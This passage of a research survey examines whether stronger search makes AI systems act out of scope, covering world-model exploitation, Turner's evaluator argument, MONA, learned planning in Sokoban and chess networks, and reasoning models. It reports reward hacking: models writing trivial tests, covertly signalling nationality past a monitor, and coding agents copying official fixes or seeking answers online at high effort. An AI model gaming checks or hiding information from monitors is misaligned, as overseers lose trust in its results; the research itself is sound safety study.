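When the program looks at the replies, it judges A correctly only if it judges both resulting positions correctly, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It wrongly accepts B only if it judges both positions to be wins, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it picks at random between moves that look equally good, it chooses A 90 per cent of the time without looking at the replies and 86 per cent of the time after looking at them. Mistaking a single win for a loss is enough to make the program reject a good move, so the risk grows with the number of replies. If A had ten replies instead of two, all leading to wins for the program, it would reject A 65 per cent of the time.

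Looking further ahead helps if positions become easier to judge. If the error rate after the replies were 5 per cent instead of 10, the program would choose A 93 per cent of the time. Similar values among neighbouring positions also help. If both replies to B lost, looking ahead with the original error rate would leave the success rate at 90 per cent, so any gain in accuracy would improve the program's play.

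Nguyen and Ramanujan describe a 2010 study by Nau and colleagues, which found that pathology, where deeper search leads to worse play, was worst in games with many possible moves, large differences between nearby positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. It was uncommon in real games, although it appeared in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah. The thesis *Research Re* (2024) notes that minimax needs a strong correlation between a position's value and the values of the positions that follow it. It also cites several studies in which deeper search was associated with better play.

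Another reason is that real games can end early. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013; first presented in 1985) compared two evaluation functions in the same game-playing program. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. A chess program often encounters checkmates and decisive captures, which even a crude evaluation can judge correctly.

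Successful Go programs such as AlphaGo use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which searches promising moves more and averages the evaluations of the positions that follow each move, so a single wrong evaluation matters less than in minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan found that more search can also make this method play worse in artificial games where one mistake decides the result. They proved that in the most unforgiving of these games this can happen even with perfect evaluations, if the search is spread widely enough. But the proof requires the exploration parameter to be far above its usual value of around 1. For a search limited to 100 positions, it has to be at least about 330.

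All these failures produce bad but legal moves. Lookahead pathology shows that more search can amplify errors in a score. A system goes out of scope only if its score or model of the world also makes some unintended action look good.

### Plans that exploit a learned world model

A *world model* is a trained network that predicts what will happen after an action. A planner can use one to evaluate many plans without carrying them out. But the planner may prefer plans whose results the model overestimates. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) use the term *planner overfitting* for behaviour optimised to exploit errors in the model.

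Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by running the planner's current best plan in a simulator after every round of search. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. In each round, the planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results and concentrates the next draw around them. Over 148 problems, its success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted results kept improving, so the peak is a turnover point like those in best-of-n.

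On average, 85 per cent of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after ten rounds of search, but only 44 per cent was real after 20. So by round 20 the planner was selecting more on the model's errors than on the quality of the plans. The predicted score barely helped to tell failed plans from successful ones.

Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving one. The model learned from both, so it underestimated how far each action would move the agent, and the planner tended to choose actions that were too large. The table compares several remedies on this task.

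| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Original, with three times as many candidates per round | 45% |
| Original, stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty where five models disagree | 61% |
| "Round-trip" check | 76% |
| Original planner, model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

The round-trip check uses a second small network, which estimates the actions that would lead from each predicted state to the next. If the estimate does not match the planned actions, the plan loses points. Planning with this check works nearly as well as planning with the corrected model, and it doesn't require anyone to know what was wrong with the data. Trying more candidates in each round did no harm here, but the small gain was not statistically significant.

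The problem was common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, that share was at most 8 per cent, and in two it was zero. Planning again after seeing the real outcome also helped a great deal. On the wall task, the released system stops each search after ten rounds and then replans. Without the check, it reached 88 per cent success by its second plan.

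Looking further ahead is a different change from searching for longer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) carries the idea of hackable rewards over to this setting, and calls a world model *exploitable* if it ranks some pair of policies the opposite way from reality. The paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable when the set of policies is rich enough, though the mistake may be tiny and a planner may never find it. The paper therefore also asks when the model and reality can disagree by more than a chosen margin ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they cannot if the planner's effective horizon is at most

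H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon is roughly the number of future steps that count, and δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. If ε is 1, the largest reward available in a single step, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1 per cent allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.01 per cent allows 101. The bound depends on the model's worst prediction, and a model trained on limited data may be badly wrong about actions it has rarely seen. According to *POMRL* (2022), Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that the best planning horizon gets longer as the model learns from more data.

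*HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon without changing the trained model. On four control tasks, the best results came from planning 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the system's normal horizon of six, while on the fourth it was still higher. Exploitation may explain only part of the drop, because the planner considered the same number of candidates as the plans got longer and so searched the possible plans less thoroughly.

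*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured over-optimism more directly, by comparing the return that planners predicted with the return they received. Predicted returns were too high by an average of 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans, with little difference between planners. A planner that combined sampling with gradients, which show how to adjust a plan to improve its score, was no more prone to exploit the model than one that used sampling alone.

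In other experiments, looking further ahead helped. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that was given only the first observation succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes when it simulated five steps at a time and 36 per cent when it simulated thirty. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), success fell from 94 to 26 per cent as goals became more distant, but replacing the planner's score with a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was raised it to 98 per cent at both distances. With another, less accurate world model, the same kind of learned score reached only 34 per cent, while a simpler score reached 70. A longer horizon is therefore not harmful in itself, and a failure at long range may come from the score as well as the model.

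Most remedies keep the planner near situations the model was trained on or train the model on new ones. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidate actions close to those of an existing policy, which reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) runs the planner's action sequences in a simulator and retrains the model on the results. This corrects the errors the planner has found so far, but the planner may later find others.

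### Turner's argument about plan evaluators

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more general argument against building agents whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. His example is an agent that should produce diamonds. One part proposes plans, and another predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent wants plans with high ratings, not diamonds as such.
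2. The evaluator greatly overrates some possible plans.
3. Some of those plans get higher ratings than any plan that really produces diamonds.
4. The agent's search is strong enough to find them.

The agent will therefore choose a plan that fools the evaluator. Suppose the best honest plan would make a thousand diamonds and is rated accurately, while another plan would make none but contains an argument that convinces the evaluator it will make a million. The agent prefers the second plan, which is the correct choice by its own standard. A more capable agent makes the problem worse, because the evaluator has to withstand a stronger search. Turner concludes that this design makes the agent and the evaluator work against each other, and that building an agent that values diamonds themselves would be better. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid a search that was likely to fool its own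 judgement.

The first premise separates this argument from the usual warning about imperfect scores. An agent that cares about diamonds may also use an evaluator, but it will treat a suspiciously high rating as a possible error, whereas an agent that cares only about the rating has no reason to. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested are of the second kind, since they only minimise predicted cost. But in six of the 13 combinations they seldom ended with a plan whose cost the model wrongly predicted to be low, so the third and fourth premises do not always hold.

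One reply is that realistic agents consider only a few of the possible plans. This weakens the fourth premise only if the process that proposes those plans does not favour ones that fool the evaluator. A process that has learned from past ratings might favour them.

A stronger reply is that the argument, even if correct, does not favour Turner's alternative. Developers would have to instil the right values through training, which may instil slightly different ones. A capable agent would then pursue the wrong goal as effectively as the other agent fools its evaluator. Turner's argument allows for flaws in the evaluator but not in the agent's values. To choose between the designs, developers would need to know which error is more likely, easier to detect and more damaging. They might also be able to strengthen the evaluator as the agent improves, for example by giving human judges AI assistance.

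This reply seems right about the comparison, but it does not refute the narrower conclusion that strong search against a fixed, exploitable evaluator is dangerous. How much the agent can exploit its evaluator also depends on how many steps it can use to do so.

### MONA: limiting the horizon of optimisation

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address what they call *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent needs several steps to hack its reward. For example, an early step might weaken a later check but gain nothing until the agent exploits the weakened check. This can be hard to detect because each step may look harmless. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes how developers train an agent with *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward.

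Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that increase the total reward over the whole task. MONA counts only the reward for the present step, to which it adds an approval score:

training signal = immediate reward + approval.

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer understands and expects to work. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its eventual results, because otherwise an early step that sets up a hack would earn credit once the hack succeeded.

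Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The test cases earned reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both versions produced multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

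In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality covertly through the tone of the summary, making the same finances seem healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. The MONA version reached roughly the best score possible without that information, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

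The third setting is a small grid in which the number of steps can vary. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects this. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera yields more reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

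The researchers computed the agent's best policy for different optimisation horizons. With an accurate approval score, an agent that optimised only one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the score, agents with very short horizons no longer did the task, but an agent with an intermediate horizon still did it without blocking the camera, even with a lot of noise. In this setting, a longer horizon helped the agent do the task up to a point, beyond which it led the agent to block the camera.

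MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. Hidden references to nationality came back because they influenced the frozen copy too. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that returns the expected answer to each test. An agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its present action, which is the problem Turner describes on a smaller scale.

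The drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Measured reward will almost always be lower than with ordinary training, although in the programming task the true results were better. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA would make a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. In January 2025 they judged the risks from existing systems too limited to justify that loss, and recommended better monitoring first.

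## Small networks that learn to plan

Engineers wrote beam search, minimax and the planners that use world models, so they knew what each one compared and what score it used. If training produces a search inside a network, the network's developers know neither at first. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training might produce such a search and give it the wrong objective. Researchers have since examined the internals of small networks that solve puzzles and play chess. Their results give much stronger support to the claim that training can produce a search than to the claim that the search might have the wrong objective.

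### Why training might produce a search

The argument assumes that doing a task well takes a certain number of bits of optimisation. Training can supply these in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the trained network can supply them by searching as it runs. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a network doesn't need to learn to search to play it. Chess has far too many positions for such rules to be enough, and the best chess programs search as they play.

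The next premise is that varied tasks favour search. Tuning has to cover every kind of task the network may meet, whereas a network that searches can put all its effort into the task in front of it. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a simple model. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and training supplies P bits of optimisation in total. Building a network that can do x bits of search on each task uses up f(x) of those bits. Training divides the rest equally among the N kinds of task, so the optimisation that reaches any one task is

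(P − f(x))/N + x.

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. As N grows, the first term shrinks but the second does not, so search becomes more worthwhile.

Suppose that f(x) = (x/c)², where a higher c means that training can build a searcher more easily. The total is then largest at x = Nc²/2. The table uses ten kinds of task and 100 bits of training.

| | Bits spent on building the search | Tuning per task | Search per task | Total per task |
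|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| c = 0.5 | 6.25 | 9.4 | 1.25 | 10.6 |
| c = 1 | 25 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

Doubling c makes the best amount of search, x, four times as large. Having more kinds of task also increases it. With c at 1, going from ten kinds to twenty would raise the best x from 5 bits to 10, and building the searcher would then use all 100 bits of training.

These figures are only illustrative. Under this cost function, weak search needs almost no bits, so a little search always helps. Suppose instead that any searcher needs an extra 10 bits before it works at all. With c at 0.5, the best searcher totals 9.6 bits, which is worse than tuning alone, so training would not produce one. With c at 1, the total is 11.5 bits, so it would. Reducing the number of bits search needs could therefore produce learned optimisers where there were none before, as well as make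 existing ones stronger.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The most important is probably the assumption that the kinds of task have nothing in common. In practice, a habit that helps with one delivery round will help with many others, so tuning achieves more than the model assumes. The running network also has limited computing power, which caps x.

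Training may also favour search because it tends to favour simple networks, and a search can be a short way to store complicated behaviour. Recording every turn through a long maze takes a lot of information, while a program that can solve any maze may take less. With enough pressure towards simplicity, training might produce the general program even if it used only one maze.

Even so, training may not be able to produce a search algorithm. It usually works by small adjustments that each improve the network's score a little, and an incomplete search algorithm may not improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They expect training to reach a search algorithm more easily in networks that can represent many kinds of computation, or that can store intermediate results and return to them.

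### Where a wrong objective could come from

Training scores a network on its behaviour, not on the objective it uses to choose actions. So an agent that heads for red objects can do as well in training as one that heads for doors, as long as every door is red.

A wrong objective may also take less computation to pursue. Pursuing the training objective directly can require long chains of reasoning that a good proxy makes unnecessary. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas disliking pain is enough to make a child avoid the injury.

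Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. This leads to clean floors as long as the floor is the easiest place to find dust. But near a potted plant, the robot could collect more by vacuuming up the soil. A stronger planner would be more likely to find this option, but a robot whose objective was a clean floor would have no reason to take it.

### Penalising computation time

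Since search takes time to run, developers could discourage it by penalising the network's computation during training. Hubinger and colleagues expect this would push training to do more of the optimisation in advance. But they also see a drawback. If a network learned to search despite the penalty, it would have less time to compute how its actions affected the training objective, so training would be more likely to produce a network that used a ready-made proxy instead.

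Suppose the penalty cut the chance that training produces a learned optimiser from 40 per cent to 20, but raised the chance that such an optimiser has a wrong objective from 30 per cent to 70. The chance of getting a learned optimiser with a wrong objective would then rise from 12 per cent to 14. These numbers are invented, and different ones would make the penalty worthwhile. Developers therefore could not tell whether the penalty had made networks safer just by counting how often the networks search.

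Network size involves a similar tradeoff, because a larger network has more room for both a search algorithm and an accurate version of the training objective.

### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a walled board. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The standard research levels have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

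In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such tasks, which carries information from each step to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. The team trained it with *model-free* reinforcement learning, so they gave it neither a planning algorithm nor a model that predicts what a move will do. Yet it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it might be planning.

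A large collection of habits could also produce good play and a benefit from extra time. To check for this, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a copy of the network and looked for plans in its internal activity (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from weighted sums of a network's activations. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square.

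Each probe had only 160 parameters and received the activations for a single square, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. Probes given the board instead of the network's activations did far worse. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions from the network's activations usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. The network sometimes started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

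A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these changes with adding random patterns of similar size.

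| Layer | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore helps to cause the moves. But the evidence comes from 25 hand-made levels of each type, with eight rotated or reflected versions of each, all much simpler than ordinary Sokoban.

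Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using a network of 1.29 million parameters on standard hard levels. Their probe could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the plan to send a box in a different direction, the agent followed the edited plan 49.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 82.5 per cent when they tried every other direction and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious deadlock. After they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

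### What extra thinking time does

To give the network more time, researchers show it the same board repeatedly and ignore its moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these *thinking steps* raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, but that the rate fell slightly with more than 16. They did not show that the network's own criterion kept improving as its results got worse, so the fall is not evidence of reward hacking.

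Thinking steps helped mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. The plans decoded with probes also became longer and more accurate over the thinking steps. Bush and colleagues found that the network began to benefit from extra thinking steps at about the same point in training as its plans became decodable with probes.

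The network also learned to gain planning time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these cycles and found that most began in the first five steps of a level. The plan was unusually poor when a cycle began, and it improved faster during cycles than at comparable times outside them. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers retrained it with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circling steps with pauses.

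This behaviour makes sense given the rewards. Solving a level earned 10 points, so six steps of pacing reduced the expected reward by as much as a six-percentage-point drop in the chance of solving it, ignoring the smaller rewards for individual boxes. The penalty for each step therefore acted as a mild penalty on computation time, and the network still paced when planning was valuable enough. Computation within a step was not penalised, so this is only a partial test of the tradeoff that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

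Later training seems to have reduced the need for thinking steps on some levels. Most of the benefit from these steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had become better at judging when to think on medium levels.

### How the network builds a plan

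A network could have a plan without searching, by improving that one plan without comparing it with others. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not search explicitly. They could not find a value that it assigned to each plan, and the thinking time that a level required did not track the amount of work done by A*, a standard search algorithm.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number for every square on the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent future movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" grid means that the network's plan includes pushing a box right from that square. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per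 cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 grids.

The network builds its plan in four steps:

1. It places high numbers next to boxes and targets, which start short pieces of path.
2. Its weights copy these numbers to the next square in the same direction, or less strongly around a corner, so the pieces grow and can join up.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which allows another path to grow.
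4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by making the numbers at a wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. To test the fourth, they built a level with two equally good routes and removed the connections by which the directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately.

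The network is a searcher in the broad sense because it develops several partial routes and keeps the one with the strongest support. It compares directions one square at a time and never seems to give a complete plan a single score, which explains why the earlier study found no separate value for each plan.

It is unclear whether such mechanisms are common. Sokoban has a simple grid, and this network keeps a matching grid in its memory, which makes planning unusually easy to learn and to detect. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network with a more ordinary design. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

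### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, is a much larger test case. Its network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters (Cruz, 2025, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*). The network normally supplies candidate moves to a Monte Carlo tree search, but it also plays well with that search switched off. Without the search, any look-ahead has to happen in a single pass through the layers.

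Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that a chess network looks ahead in tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play. They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations, one square at a time, into a run on the original position. Copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would end had an unusually strong effect on the choice of the first move. They also found components that carry information from the second move back to the first. A simple probe could predict the second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

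These tests show that the network uses a future move when it chooses its current one, but they show less about how many alternatives it compares, because they follow a single line of play.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) then found many positions where this look-ahead works but the network still plays the wrong move. They passed each layer's activations directly to the network's final stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move and later layers replaced it. About 87 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead.

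The look-ahead itself seemed intact. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and got similar patterns, though some effects were weaker. For example, in 61.6 per cent of the puzzles, cutting one connection that carries information from the player's second move back to the first affected the choice more than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same component.

They attribute the wrong choices to a learned preference for safe play, which suits most positions but not these. To test this, they adjusted the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a more general set, the solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. However, the adjusted network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so the adjustment did more than stop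 later layers from replacing good moves. It may simply have made the network more aggressive.

The training objective did not cause the network's errors. Leela's network learns to match the moves that a tree search examines most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the winning move. The network has a separate output that predicts who will win, and in 97 per cent of the puzzles this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

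A learned search can find a solution without choosing it, just as an external search can. The full Leela program does find the winning moves with enough tree search, although the final layer makes this take longer. Testing a network alone may therefore understate what it will do inside a search loop. The same might be true of a network that represents an out-of-scope solution but rarely chooses it, though the chess results don't show how often that happens.

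### What the studies show about objectives

Evidence that a network plans does not show what its goal is. In ordinary Sokoban levels, an agent that pursues the full reward and one that only tries to put boxes on targets behave almost identically, much like the two agents in the mazes with red doors.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a difference between the reward and the numbers in the network's path grids. They regard these numbers as a learned value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network usually chooses the path with the higher number. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers do not depend on path length. The network still tends to take shorter paths because they join up first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

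They conclude from this that learned optimisers that act in an environment exist. That seems reasonable if a learned objective can be a set of local preferences. It is less clear under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires the system to contain an explicitly represented objective. The preference for short paths comes instead from the way the paths grow. Leela also fits that definition awkwardly, because its prediction of who will win often conflicts with its choice of move. Neither network has an obvious single criterion that ranks everything it considers.

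The difference in the Sokoban network is also harmless. The network may waste a few steps, but it still puts boxes on targets. Taufeeque and colleagues note that other researchers have trained agents that pursue unintended goals. To test the risk from stronger search, someone would have to find an unintended goal in a network that has been shown to search, and then strengthen the search without changing the goal.

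The closest Sokoban experiment to this changed the weights that extend the paths. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls. On simple but long zigzag levels, it failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.2 improved its search enough to solve such levels up to 25 by 25, and multiplying them by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level.

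This made the network more capable and, as far as the experiment shows, no less faithful to its task. But the network's goal was already close to the right one, so the experiment could not have revealed the danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The experiment also did not strictly hold the objective fixed. The same weights extend the paths and produce the preference for short ones, so changing the search may also change that preference.

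*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes an agent whose search is easier to observe. The agent usually makes 19 imagined moves in a learned world model before each real move. It learns which moves to imagine and how to use the results. After 50 million frames of training, it solved 94.5 per cent of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7 per cent for the same learning algorithm without the world model.

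Chung and colleagues train the imagined moves on the rewards that the agent receives in the real game, and argue that this prevents the agent from exploiting errors in its model. A plan that works only in the agent's imagination does earn no reward in training. Planners that simply choose the plan with the best predicted outcome, such as those that Tian and colleagues tested, lack this safeguard. But the method doesn't protect against model errors that first matter after training, and rewarding the right result doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right objective.

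None of these Sokoban and chess experiments strengthened a search while holding a wrong objective fixed. Researchers could do this by training an agent on levels where every target has a coloured marker beside it, then moving the markers away from the targets. If the agent then pushed boxes towards the markers, the researchers could vary its thinking time and count how many boxes reached the markers and how many reached the targets. If the 2019 argument is right, extra time should make the agent better at getting boxes to the markers. Extra time might instead make no difference, or help the agent form plans that get boxes to both markers and targets.

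### Redirecting a learned search

A search that pursues the wrong objective could be useful if developers could replace that objective, as the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2022. He assumes that an advanced network will contain a general-purpose search that can work towards many goals, and that it will represent the concepts people care about in a recognisable form. With good enough tools for reading networks, developers could find the search, locate the part that specifies its goal, and replace it with the concept they want.

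For example, a learned delivery planner might rank plans by recorded lateness but also contain an accurate concept of a parcel reaching its customer. Developers would make the search rank plans using that concept instead. They would not need to design a reward that produced the right objective in training, and the search would keep its full strength.

The Sokoban interventions show that researchers can sometimes change what a learned planner does by editing its activations. These edits changed the network's route but not its goal, and when the editing stopped, the network often went back to a plan of its own. Redirecting the search would require a lasting change that led the network to plan for a different goal.

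It may also be impossible to separate the search from its goal. A chess program such as Stockfish can search for any outcome that its programmers can score, but much of its strength comes from knowledge about winning. If they changed the goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, its estimates of who is winning would guide the search poorly, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. In the Sokoban network, the same weights produce both the paths and the preference for short ones.

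The Sokoban network has learned where a box goes when the agent pushes it and that walls block boxes, and this knowledge would still help with almost any new goal that involves moving boxes. Wentworth's proposal becomes more plausible if advanced networks rely mostly on such general knowledge. But if a network considers just ten plans, and habits from its old goal determine which ten, giving it a new goal will only change which of those ten it picks.

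Another obstacle is that the method does not work at all until developers understand the network almost completely. A deceptive network might hide its real goal from the tools they use to find it, and early in training, a network may not yet have the concept they want to insert. Other approaches can use partial results. In *debate*, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and even a fragment of evidence about what one of them is computing could help the judge.

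Even if the replacement succeeded, Turner's problem of plans that fool an evaluator would remain, because the search would now rank plans by the inserted concept. The planner may have learned to recognise deliveries well enough to predict ordinary rounds without having to detect plans that only look like deliveries.

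## Language models that reason for longer

Developers use reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. A reasoning model puts much of its working into ordinary text, whereas researchers needed probes to read the Sokoban network's plans. Many reasoning models have an *effort* setting, or a limit on tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), to control how much working they do. Researchers can therefore give one model the same task with more or less reasoning and count how often it goes out of scope.

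Raising the effort setting doesn't change the model's weights, so it isolates search better than comparing two models does. It is still an imperfect control, because companies don't publish how the setting works, and an agent that uses tools may also take more actions at higher effort.

### How far written working is a search

On a logic puzzle, a reasoning model may propose an arrangement, check it against the clues, abandon it and try another. This is a search in the sense used so far, and it is learned, because nobody programmed the loop. The same network generates the options, evaluates them and determines when to stop, whereas best-of-n uses a separate evaluator. Each attempt can make use of earlier failures.

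Longer reasoning does not always mean a better search. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, compared models' shortest and longest answers to the same kind of logic puzzle. The models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest answers, but in the longest they often tried every possible arrangement and doubted deductions they had already made.

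A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determines its answer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a pay rise lost by admitting that a colleague did the work. The models favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time when they had to answer at once. Reasoning first made them more likely to favour honesty, and the effect generally grew as the required length of the reasoning rose from 1 sentence to 64.

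Yuan and colleagues then cut off any part of the reasoning that revealed the decision and asked a second model to predict the decision from the rest. It correctly predicted about 97 per cent of the honest decisions but only about 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, which is no better than chance. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the activations also reversed deceptive decisions much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that generating text changes the model's internal state until it settles on a more stable answer, which is usually the honest one. If so, part of the benefit of longer reasoning comes from this process rather than from comparing options.

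Similar gaps appear in programming, where *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes code containing a reward hack that the written reasoning omits or presents as legitimate. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) notes that the length of the reasoning, measured in tokens, also only loosely tracks the computation a model performs.

### Reward hacking at different effort levels

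Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect of effort on out-of-scope behaviour, in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. They tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. In the original version, a code repository's history could contain the official fix, so an agent could copy it instead of solving the task. Sun and colleagues also ran a corrected version, in which they deleted the history and restricted internet access. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

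| Behaviour | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Read the official fix (original version) | 15.9% of tasks | 75.0% of tasks |
| Tried to find an answer online (corrected version) | 9.1% of tasks | 68.2% of tasks |

At extra-high effort, the model solved 77.3 per cent of the tasks in the original version and 59.1 per cent in the corrected one. At their highest effort, all eight models in the study solved fewer tasks in the corrected version than in the original. Part of the apparent improvement in programming at high effort therefore probably came from better access to the answers.

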